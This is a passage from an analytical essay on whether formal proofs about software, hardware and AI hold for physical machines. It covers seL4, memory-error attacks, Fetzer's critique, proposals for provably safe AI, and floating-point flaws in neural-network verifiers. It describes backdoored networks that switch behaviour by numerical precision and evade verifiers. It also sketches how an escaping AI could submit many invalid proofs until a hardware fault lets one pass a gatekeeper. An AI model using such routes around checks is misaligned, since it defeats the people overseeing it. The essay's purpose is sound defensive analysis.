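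The usual method is to match the two descriptions step by step. Let R(c, a) mean that the code's state c is a correct way of storing the specification's state a. In the specification, the waiting tasks might simply form a set, while the code stores them as a chain of memory cells in which each cell holds the address of the next. Two things then need proof:

- the starting states match, so R(c₀, a₀) holds;
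- whenever R(c, a) holds and the code can go from c to c′, the specification can go from a to some a′ such that R(c′, a′) holds.

By induction, every run of the code, however long, matches some run of the specification. So if no run of the specification lets one program overwrite another's data, no run of the code does either.

The hardware model enters with the phrase "the code can go from c to c′". What the code can do next depends on H, the rule for how each step changes the machine's state. The full theorem is therefore:

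*If the machine follows H, then the specification allows everything the code does.*

A bit flip takes the machine to a state that H doesn't permit, and the second condition covers only steps that H permits. The new state might not match any state of the specification. For instance, if the flip changes an address in the chain of waiting tasks, the chain may lead to a cell that doesn't contain a task.

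### What seL4's developers assume

The best-known verified system is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and decides which programs may use which memory and devices. A chain of proofs shows that seL4's specification implies security properties, such as that no application can change data without authorisation, and that the C code refines the specification. On some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code refines the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

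seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. They have found small defects in every class of its unverified code, including the parts that depend on assumptions about hardware.

*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind seL4's proofs. Two concern code that the proofs leave out: about 340 lines of assembly (on ARM processors), which handle kernel entry and direct hardware access, and about 1,200 lines of boot code. The developers see no obstacle in principle to verifying both, and they have proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification.

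The central hardware assumption is that the machine behaves as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. A separate assumption covers two parts of the processor that the model mostly omits. The cache keeps fast copies of recently used memory, and the translation lookaside buffer keeps recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. The proofs assume that the assembly code manages both correctly, so that they never affect what the kernel does. If the code fails to do this, the kernel may read an out-of-date value, and the machine then departs from the model even though the hardware has no fault.

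The developers also assume that no device interferes with memory. Some devices, such as many network cards, use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or badly programmed DMA device could overwrite the kernel. Under the addition rule from the first section, every memory cell that the instruction doesn't write to keeps its value, and a stray DMA write breaks that rule just as a bit flip does. The developers say that the proofs carry over to a system with DMA devices only if someone verifies the drivers too.

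For virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs apart, the developers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet for its own memory to behave normally, then proved that it meets them. They warn that they could have missed a condition.

The last assumption, needed only for the proof that secrets don't leak, is that the model includes every channel through which information can escape. The developers know this is false, because the model omits timing, and a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem still holds, but only for the channels in the model.

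seL4's developers write that if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes memory, "the correctness predictions of our proof do not apply". The damage depends on where the change happens. The proofs don't rely on ordinary applications behaving well, so they still cover the kernel after a bit flip in an application's own data, because the application could have caused the same state itself. A flip in the tables that record which memory an application may write to is more serious. Flipping one bit there can make a read-only region writable, and a correctly working kernel will then enforce the wrong permissions.

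### Random memory errors against a type-safety proof

How often a random bit flip does serious harm depends heavily on the software that is running. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) cite an earlier finding that an error in the stored code of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, compromised its security about 0.1% of the time. They then measured what happens when a program is written to exploit memory errors.

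Govindavajhala and Appel attacked the Java virtual machine, which runs programs from untrusted sources. The virtual machine protects itself by type checking each program before it starts, to verify that the program never treats one kind of data as another. Researchers had proved the type system sound, meaning that a program that passes the check can't access data it has no right to. But Govindavajhala and Appel point out that all such proofs assume the computer "faithfully executes its specified instruction set".

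They wrote a program that passes the check and does no harm on a machine that runs it faithfully. The program arranges its data so that most single-bit errors in that data would let it take over the virtual machine, then waits for an error. To simulate cosmic rays, they flipped random bits anywhere in the computer's physical memory. The program took over IBM's virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials (33%) and Sun's in 112 of 292 (38%), close to the 32% and 34% that their formula predicted. It succeeded about 70% of the time when the flip was within its own memory. In a smaller experiment, they caused real memory errors by heating the chips, and the program took over both virtual machines.

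These faults flipped random bits, and the attacker chose only the program. That choice raised the chance that a random error would be disastrous from about one in a thousand to one in three, though the comparison is rough because the ssh figure is for errors in code and the Java figure is for errors anywhere in memory. A safety argument therefore needs to estimate how much harm a fault does as well as how often faults happen, because the harm can change by a factor of hundreds on the same hardware.

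Govindavajhala and Appel recommend error-correcting memory, which many PCs of the time lacked, and software that shuts the system down when errors become frequent. They add that the protection has to cover the whole path between memory and processor, because their program needs only to receive a wrong value, wherever the error occurred.

### Verifying the processor too

The seL4 proofs take the processor's behaviour as given. Other researchers have built what they call verified stacks, in which a proof covers the processor's design as well as the software. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, did this with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof, and a simple processor of their own called Silver. One of their examples is a program that counts the words in its input. They proved four results about it and joined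 them into a single theorem:

1. The source program outputs the correct number of words.
2. The compiled machine code does what the source program does, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory.
3. The code that handles input and output behaves as the compiler's proof requires.
4. For any number k of instructions, there is a number m of clock cycles after which the circuit is in the state that the instruction set specifies after k instructions.

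The fourth result turns a rule like "R3 becomes R1 + R2" from an assumption into a theorem about a circuit written in Verilog, a language that engineers use to describe hardware. The researchers proved that C, the model of the circuit, implies H. Since H implies that the program is correct, C does too. The remaining assumption about hardware concerns circuits instead of instructions. The theorem also assumes that the memory outside the processor behaves as modelled and holds the right program and data at the start.

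Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, applied the same idea to a more realistic device. One machine-checked proof covers its application, device drivers, compiler and processor. They wanted to catch the bugs that arise when the developers of neighbouring layers make slightly different assumptions, which is hard when each layer has a separate proof. According to a talk abstract from PLDI (2020), a programming languages conference, the device is a lightbulb controller that takes commands over Ethernet, and its proofs are "free of axioms beyond standard ones", meaning axioms of logic. Whoever applies the theorem to a physical controller has to supply the claim that the controller matches the model. That claim isn't among the proof's axioms because it isn't a mathematical statement.

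Much still has to happen between a circuit description and a working chip. Lööw and colleagues ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, and relied on Xilinx's Vivado, a commercial design suite, to turn the Verilog into a configuration. *Lutsig* reports that hardware developers normally have to chain several unverified tools together to do this, and presents a verified Verilog compiler to shorten the chain. In *Building a Trustworthy Computing Platform*, Somlo (2019) warns that a compromised tool could turn a clean description into a malicious chip and that a malicious factory could add a back door. Many FPGAs also keep their configuration in memory, where a bit flip can change the circuit.

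Even with trustworthy tools and a trustworthy factory, a verified design wouldn't prevent the faults that companies have measured in their fleets. Verification rules out design errors, which Mitra and colleagues excluded from their counts. Their estimate of about 1,000 silently corrupting chips per million would therefore have been the same if Google had proved all its processor designs correct.

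### Fetzer's argument

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the gap between proofs and physical machines makes program verification impossible in principle. His article followed up a 1979 critique by the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who had objected that hardly anyone checks proofs about programs the way mathematicians check each other's proofs. Fetzer largely set their argument aside and attacked the view of C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who had written that the consequences of executing a program can in principle be worked out from its text by "purely deductive reasoning". Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gives a sympathetic account of Fetzer's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

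1. Deduction gives certainty only about abstract objects.
2. An algorithm is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
3. We learn how physical systems behave from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Three of Fetzer's critics summarized him as also concluding that trying to guarantee that programs are reliable offered little to gain and much to lose. He accepted their summary with a qualification.

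*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". It said that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because verification researchers didn't claim absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and others had claimed just that. He said he didn't think verification was useless, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

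Part of the dispute is about a phrase that Barwise left out of Hoare's sentence. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to Barwise that the original sentence was about executing a program "in any given environment". The environment includes the hardware, so Hoare may have been making only a conditional claim of the form "if H, then S". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical machine or a mathematical model of it. If it means the machine, Fetzer is right and the proof is impossible. A proof about the model is possible, but it is only as useful as the model is accurate.

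Barwise's distinction seems to settle the logical question. Nobody can prove that a physical chip follows H, and a conclusion that depends on H can't be more certain than H. But the same is true of all applied mathematics, including the calculations behind a bridge, and it gives no reason to think that H is often false. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) makes a similar comparison with physics, where theorems are also about models. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

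But testing also has limits. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Facebook's core 59 similarly failed only on particular inputs.

The more practical reply to Fetzer is that a conditional proof reduces how much one has to trust. For an unverified kernel, the trusted computing base (everything a guarantee depends on that hasn't been verified) includes the hardware and every line of code. The seL4 proofs remove about 10,000 lines from it and leave about 1,500, plus the specification and the proof checker. The hardware stays in the trusted computing base, but an unverified kernel needs the same hardware to work. If software errors are much more common than hardware faults, this is a large improvement. McCarthy (1989) argued in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that machines may fail, but machine error is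 not the usual reason that programs miss their specifications.

### Where verified systems have failed

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools, one of which could approve any program if the prover crashed.

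They found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. Users of four similar unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems are bigger and have far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

Fetzer was right that a proof is only as good as the match between its model and the real system, since all 16 bugs came from mismatches between the two. But if he thought proofs had little to offer, he was wrong, because the proven part had no bugs. The mismatches were mostly ordinary mistakes about other software, such as assuming that the network never delivers the same message twice, and had nothing to do with the physical nature of computers.

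One bug in Verdi arose because the proof did not account for the limit on stack memory, which holds a program's unfinished function calls. A function generated from verified code called itself once for each entry that a lagging server had missed. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack and crashed the server that was helping the lagging one catch up, even though the chip was working properly. CakeML's compiler theorem accounts for this limit by explicitly allowing a program to stop early when memory runs out.

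The number of lines in a trusted computing base is a poor guide to where the risk lies. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs in interface code that was typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny share of the trusted computing base. They excluded hardware errors from the study, so it only weakly supports McCarthy's view that hardware errors matter less.

### What one fault does to the guarantee

Developers of verified software often state what they assume about the hardware, and seL4's developers do so in more detail than most. Their model of the machine may still be incomplete, as Verdi's stack overflow shows.

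Logically, one hardware fault is enough to void the guarantee of a refinement theorem. In practice, many bit flips do no harm, and restarting the computer often returns it to a state where the proof applies. But a restart doesn't repair a defective chip or correct corrupted data saved after the fault.

Some verified systems can keep working after losing a limited number of servers. The protocols in IronFleet and Verdi are designed for servers that crash. A server with a processor like core 59 stays in the group and sends wrong answers, which these protocols weren't designed to handle.

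A refinement proof also provides no way to detect hardware faults, and it may make them harder to detect. Programmers often include checks for conditions that should never occur, such as a task list that contains something other than a task. Once a theorem shows that the condition can't occur, the check looks unnecessary and someone may delete it, even though it might be the only thing that would catch the error on a faulty chip.

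The seL4 list covers both random failure and tampering with a single assumption, that the hardware works correctly. That is reasonable for a theorem, which needs both to be absent, but a user estimating how likely the assumption is to fail has to consider them separately. Even for random failures, the likelihood depends on what else the machine is running. Govindavajhala and Appel thought that a desktop computer of 2003 might go several months without a memory error. If 1,000 such computers each had one error every 100 days, there would be ten errors a day in total. Most would probably pass unnoticed if the computers were running ordinary software, but if they were all running the program from the experiment, about three computers a day would be taken over.

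## Do proposals for provably safe AI remove the assumption?

seL4's developers list correct hardware among the things their proofs assume. Some AI researchers want to go further and prove that whole AI systems are safe, including the chips they run on. If they succeeded, faithful execution would be a theorem instead of an assumption. As they stand, their proposals replace the old hardware assumption with two others: that a particular chip matches a physical model of it, and that the machine checking the proofs works correctly. Both may be easier to defend, but neither is a theorem.

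### Hardware that acts only on proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. An AI can't prove a false theorem, however clever it is, so people could use the work of an AI they don't trust as long as it comes with a proof they can check.

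The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that running it will meet some specification, such as never reading another program's memory. The receiving computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or why. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to AI:

1. People write the specification, with help from AI.
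2. An AI learns how to do the task, probably as a neural network.
3. An AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code and proves that the code meets the specification.
4. A device checks the proof and refuses to run the code unless the proof is valid.

The device might be a GPU, a drone or a DNA synthesiser. AIs may write the code and the proof, but never the proof checker. The final code would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify.

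Hardware has two roles in these proposals. The device must be provably unable to break its rules, and hardware also checks the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the security of the whole system rests on the checking hardware. Their list of open problems includes a framework for bounding the error of treating a physical device as a computation, and a proof that the device will detect every physically possible attack. So they recognise the hardware assumption and leave its removal to future work, although elsewhere they compare the device's rules to the laws of physics.

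A fault could defeat such a device by changing the checker's verdict from "invalid" to "valid". It could also strike after a correct check. The proof applies only to the exact code that was checked, so if a bit of that code later flips in memory, the device runs a program that the proof doesn't cover.

Tegmark and Omohundro also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. For hardware, whether a proof exists depends on which faults the axioms allow. If the axioms describe a chip that never makes errors, a proof may exist, but it doesn't apply to any chip that a factory can make. If the axioms allow any bit to flip at any time, then "this device never acts without a valid proof" is false in some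 of the situations they allow, so it has no proof. A designer might still be able to prove a weaker property, such as that no single flipped bit makes the device act without a valid proof.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A year later, a larger group that includes both men set out a broader approach. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes systems with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't, in both cases assuming the world model is right.

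For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other parts, the weather, the road and the people on it. It need not predict what each pedestrian will do, because it can list everything a pedestrian might do and require the car to be safe in every case. The specification might then cap the probability of a collision, and the verifier would check the driving system against both. The resulting guarantee has the form:

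*If the world model holds, then the system violates the specification with probability at most δ.*

The guarantee still has the familiar form "if H, then S", with the hardware model as one part of a much larger description of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as covering the AI agent and its hardware, and they require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Read literally, this requirement includes the effects of chip faults.

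"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 4 requires formal verification that the model follows from the laws of physics, which the paper calls very ambitious and expects to take immense computation. For processors, it adopts the earlier proposal's physics-based proofs, partly because attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. But in one of its examples, an AI that manages a data centre, the world model includes "cryptographically secured hardware". The example assumes that the hardware is secure and includes nothing that would establish it.

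The approach can account for hardware faults because its guarantees can be probabilities. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. A system proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A chip fault is one way for the model to be wrong. If faults were the only way, and ε were 10^-12, a proof covering a billion steps would hold in reality with probability about 0.999. Dalrymple and colleagues don't estimate ε for any actual hardware.

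### Where the work stands in 2026

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million research programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is based on this approach. Its first leader, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

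That plan has changed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use its tools. Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, dropped a planned funding round for physical systems, and made cybersecurity its first application.

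Hardware security is on the new list of possible applications, so provably compliant hardware is a research goal and not yet something an AI developer can buy. The programme's central tool also introduces its own hardware assumption. Fleets of AI agents would fill a database with theorems, each stored only after a proof check. Ammann writes that every stored theorem would be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", a caveat that omits the computer running the checker.

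The omission matters because the design saves time by not rechecking old theorems when a new one is added. If a fault let in a false theorem, it would stay, and thousands of agents might build on it. They might even derive a contradiction, and from it a "proof" of anything, as in the Gödel machine. Occasionally rechecking the whole database on different machines would probably prevent this, and would take much less computation than finding the proofs did.

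### Can a proof cover a physical machine?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs work on symbols and that nobody will get strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. He thinks researchers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of those systems over short periods. Much of his argument is about biology. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, one might have to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Chips are a far easier case, because engineers design them to behave like their mathematical descriptions.

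Two of Dickson's points do apply to chips. One is about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that no bug in the landing software would make it fail, but they had no such guarantee against a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer that ran it.

A proof about a hardware design doesn't show that the machine in use matches the design, with the same transistors and wires and no defects or back doors. For hardware, this is the most serious objection to proposals for provably safe AI. By Google's count, about one processor in a thousand silently corrupts data, yet a proof about the design nominally covers the faulty processors as well as the working ones. Ammann lists a version of this problem as unsolved, since people who receive a proof need a reason to believe that it is about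 the system they have. Attestation, in which a hardware component signs a statement of what the machine has loaded, can help to identify the software but doesn't show that the chip executes it correctly.

Omohundro replied that we understand the relevant physics very well. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, predicts every experiment at energies below about 10^11 electronvolts to high accuracy, and chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers use a stack of simpler models, so chip designers can work with digital circuits and leave the electrodynamics to a lower layer. Others in the discussion objected that nobody derives the upper layers from the lower ones, and that engineers rely on measurements to fill the gaps.

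Omohundro seems right that missing physical laws are not the obstacle for chips. But physical laws describe what happens from a given starting point. Engineers can use them to predict what a particle does to a memory cell, but not whether a particle will arrive during a proof check or whether a particular chip has a manufacturing flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in another footnote that a perfect model of physical dynamics isn't sufficient for safety, because the answer also depends on initial conditions that have to be measured.

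His other main reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. He applies this to the Rowhammer attack on memory by proposing to build a formal model of the memory chip's electrical behaviour, work out every access pattern that flips bits, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. This is a good answer for an effect that follows a known rule, because the hardware model can include it, but it doesn't help with a defect nobody has found.

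The discussion also turned to the container ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. One participant remarked that proving the ship would keep its power is impossible at the level of basic physics but trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, where power supplies never fail. Omohundro answered that in general we can't prevent physical failures, but we can bound their probability, limit the damage and make them harder to exploit. This claim is more modest and much easier to defend than the 2023 paper's description of breaking a device's contract as provably physically impossible. Dickson argues that probabilistic guarantees are worth little against a determined adversary unless they are very close to 100%. A careful design might achieve that for random faults, but we can't assume the same for faults the adversary can cause.

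In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that verifying an AI against a world model still requires someone to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time studying specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection by noting that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

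For hardware, moving the problem is mostly an improvement. One model of a processor serves every program that runs on it, and years of use by millions of people test it. A model of how people will react to a chatbot has neither advantage. Hatfield-Dodds's remark about arithmetic is more damaging for hardware. He says that a verifier's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers.

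### Networks that pass in theory and fail in use

Neural-network verifiers already exist, and most of them try to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to an input changes the network's answer. Let f(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. For an image x*, the verifier tries to show that

*f(x) ≥ 0 for every x within distance ε of x\*.*

Most verifiers treat the network f as a function of exact real numbers. The computer that runs the network rounds after nearly every operation, so it computes a slightly different function even when the hardware works correctly. The proof's hardware model is therefore false for every machine that will run the network.

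The difference matters when the margin is tiny, and Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then found the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the label, and randomly adjusted its pixels by up to two ten-millionths until rounding error changed the label. They tested 32 images from each of two standard datasets on five implementations of the same network, and the verifier's claim proved false in 82 of 320 cases, including at least one for every implementation. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast one for GPUs, failed in half of its 64 cases. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for undimmed test images.

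An attacker who supplies the network can do much worse by making its behaviour depend on the machine's numerical precision. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0, because 2^24 + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format holds. In the 64-bit format, the result is 1. A neuron that computes this sum can therefore detect the precision and switch on a hidden behaviour. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such neurons into a network that reads handwritten digits. It labelled 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

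They also built neurons that detect the order of addition. One network with such neurons was right 0.11% of the time when a GPU processed images one by one, and 98.11% of the time when the same GPU and software library processed them in batches of ten. A verifier and a user could easily differ in a setting such as batch size without either noticing.

Szász and colleagues then tried eight well-known verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the backdoor that responds to precision and the hardest of the three that respond to the order of addition, although no environment in the study triggered the latter. All eight caught the easiest of the three, and four caught the one in between, which the researchers attributed to luck.

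The fix is to verify the computation the machine will actually perform. Szász and colleagues show that one standard method becomes sound if the machine always adds in a known order at a known precision and the verifier does the same. ByteDance's engineers fixed the order throughout their training jobs for less than 0.01% extra time, so this may add little time, at least for a company that controls its own machines. However, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the file formats for exchanging networks leave out the necessary details, so a few researchers verify the network as a program, usually in C. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse, evenly spaced values, so that the machine can round away every small discrepancy.

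*TAO* (2025) describes a different method that checks the results of a run and accepts them if each operation's output falls within a set tolerance. It doesn't require identical bits or trusted hardware. It could catch a large hardware error but would accept one within the tolerance. Jia and Rinard showed that tiny errors can change an answer when the margin is also tiny.

If a verifier models every rounding step correctly, a healthy chip will behave as the proof assumes. But the proof still depends on the chip following those steps, and no verifier in these studies addresses how often real chips fail to do so.

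### Is checking a proof cheap and reliable?

Tegmark and Omohundro write that proofs are "cheap to check with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". They are right that proofs are easy to check. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one takes time roughly in proportion to its length. They cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python. But the trusted computing base also includes the software that runs Python, the operating system and the processor.

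In 2008, the mathematician Thomas Hales, who was working on a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, was already considering memory errors in proof checking. The risk to a single check is small, about one in a million for an hour on one chip, and most of those errors would only make the checker reject a valid proof.

A recent proof is an example of a very large computer check. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. The proof, which he found with the company's AI model, Claude, was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities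 behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

If a proof like this had a gap, it would pass a check only if a hardware error happened to hide the gap, and it would pass a second check on a different machine only if another error hid the same gap. If each error had a probability of one in a million, the probability of passing three independent checks would be 10^-18. Repeating the check on different machines therefore rules out stray particles, failing memory and defective cores for all practical purposes. The short version has about 220 times fewer lines, so checking it probably also gives hardware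 errors much less time to occur.

Repeating a check does not rule out errors with a shared cause. If every check uses the same checking program, a bug in it can produce the same wrong verdict each time, and so can a design error in a processor that all the machines use. Separately written checkers and different types of processor reduce these risks.

If a bit of the statement being proved changed, everyone might confirm the wrong theorem. A change to the proof before it is checked wouldn't matter, because any text that passes a correct checker is a valid proof. People can guard against a changed statement by reading it. The Riemann hypothesis is short and familiar to mathematicians, but a specification for a safe AI would probably be longer and less familiar, which would make a change harder to notice.

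The proof-checking devices that Tegmark and Omohundro want would have less time to catch errors than mathematicians have. Anyone can recheck a theorem for years, and a mistaken approval does little damage in the meantime, but a drone may have to decide at once and can't undo what it does. Suppose a million devices each check ten proofs a second, and each check takes a millisecond. Together they keep the equivalent of 10,000 chips busy, so at one corruption per million chip-hours, a check goes wrong about every four days. Running every check on two chips would make wrong approvals from random errors extremely rare, at perhaps twice the cost.

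The approved program still has to run, however many times the device checks the proof. Running it on 10,000 chips for a year would take 88 million chip-hours and produce roughly 20 to 90 corruptions at the rates companies have measured. Engineers can make the proof check very reliable because it is a small job that can be repeated, but running the program is a large job that can't be repeated once the program has acted on the world.

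### How a fault would affect these guarantees

These proposals address hardware more openly than most work on AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro identify the checking hardware as the core of their system, and Dalrymple and colleagues include hardware in the definition of the guarantee. Makers of neural-network verifiers have been less careful. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but their proofs still apply to a network that computes with exact numbers.

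How much damage one fault does depends on the form of the guarantee and on where the fault occurs. If the guarantee is that a DNA synthesiser never makes a dangerous sequence without a valid proof of safety, one wrong approval makes it false, and the result may be irreversible. A probability bound still holds if its calculation includes faults. If it doesn't, the true risk can exceed the bound by up to the probability of a harmful fault, which could be negligible compared with a bound of 1% but much larger than a bound of one in a trillion. In an image classifier, an error in one calculation affects one answer, but an error in a stored weight can affect every answer until someone reloads the network.

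Operators would notice if one of these faults made the checker reject a valid proof, because the device would stop working, but they would miss a fault that made it accept an invalid proof, because the device would keep running. Storing every proof and rechecking it later on another machine would expose the mistake, but only after the device had acted. The tamper sensors that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would monitor conditions such as temperature, radiation and electric fields, which may all look normal in a chip with a manufacturing defect.

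Accidental faults are also easier to handle than deliberate attacks, and these proposals are meant to work against an AI that is trying to escape. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's digital logic wouldn't cover this, because the capacitor isn't part of that logic, and random tests would be unlikely to trigger it. Even without such a back door, an AI whose proof fails can submit another. It could send millions of invalid proofs, each designed so that as many single-bit errors as possible would make it pass, and wait for a fault to make one pass, much as Govindavajhala and Appel's program waited for a memory error.

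## Do stored weights show what the running model computes?

Large language models are too big and untidy for the verifiers in the last section, so researchers who want to know what a model will do often study its weights instead. They look for a mechanism, meaning a group of weights that together do an identifiable job, such as recognising a dangerous request or switching on a hidden behaviour when a trigger phrase appears. Their argument about the deployed system then runs:

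1. The weights file defines a function f, and f contains (or lacks) the mechanism M.
2. The deployed system computes f.
3. So the deployed system contains (or lacks) M.

Nearly all the work goes into step 1. Step 2 is easy to leave unstated because people use the word "model" for the file, the function and the service that answers their questions. Step 2 assumes that the server's program computes the function the researchers analysed, and that the server's chips execute that program faithfully. The published evidence suggests that the first assumption fails far more often than the second.

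### From the file to the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses the scores to pick one. Much happens to the weights before the server picks a token.

A weights file is a list of labelled numbers that a program has to load and combine correctly, and the program on a server usually differs from the one that researchers use. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs, that made answers worse without any error message. About a quarter were in the code that defines or configures the model. In one case, which developers spent months trying to explain with wrong theories, vLLM mishandled the layers of Google's Gemma 3 that should use only a recent stretch of the text. The model's accuracy on one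 benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and when asked to total a food order, it answered $29 in the reference program and $100 in vLLM.

Companies that serve an open model from the same published weights can offer noticeably different systems. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Moonshot AI compared providers of its Kimi K2 model with a reference version, some providers' tool use was only 61–72% similar to the reference.

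Many companies also convert the weights to a more compact number format, and the conversion can go wrong. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) counts 22 bugs that produced incorrect model files, including one that left a 4-bit file incomplete. Even a correct conversion changes the function. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two common 16-bit formats on identical hardware, always taking the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text. The texts diverged mainly where two tokens were almost tied. In one small model, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and 5.9 in matched cases where they agreed. After one token changes, the model continues from a different text, so the answers can become very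 different.

Next, a compiler turns the model's program into instructions for a particular chip, merging and rearranging operations to save time. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat et al., 2026) reports more than 142 resolved bugs in Google's compiler for its TPU chips, the vast majority of which silently produced wrong numbers. In one, writing a value to position 5 of a list also overwrote position 261, because the compiler numbered the positions with an 8-bit integer, which starts again after 256 values. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a compiler with similar problems. Silently wrong outputs from compiled models made up 19.2% of all the issues its developers marked as high priority over a year, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026).

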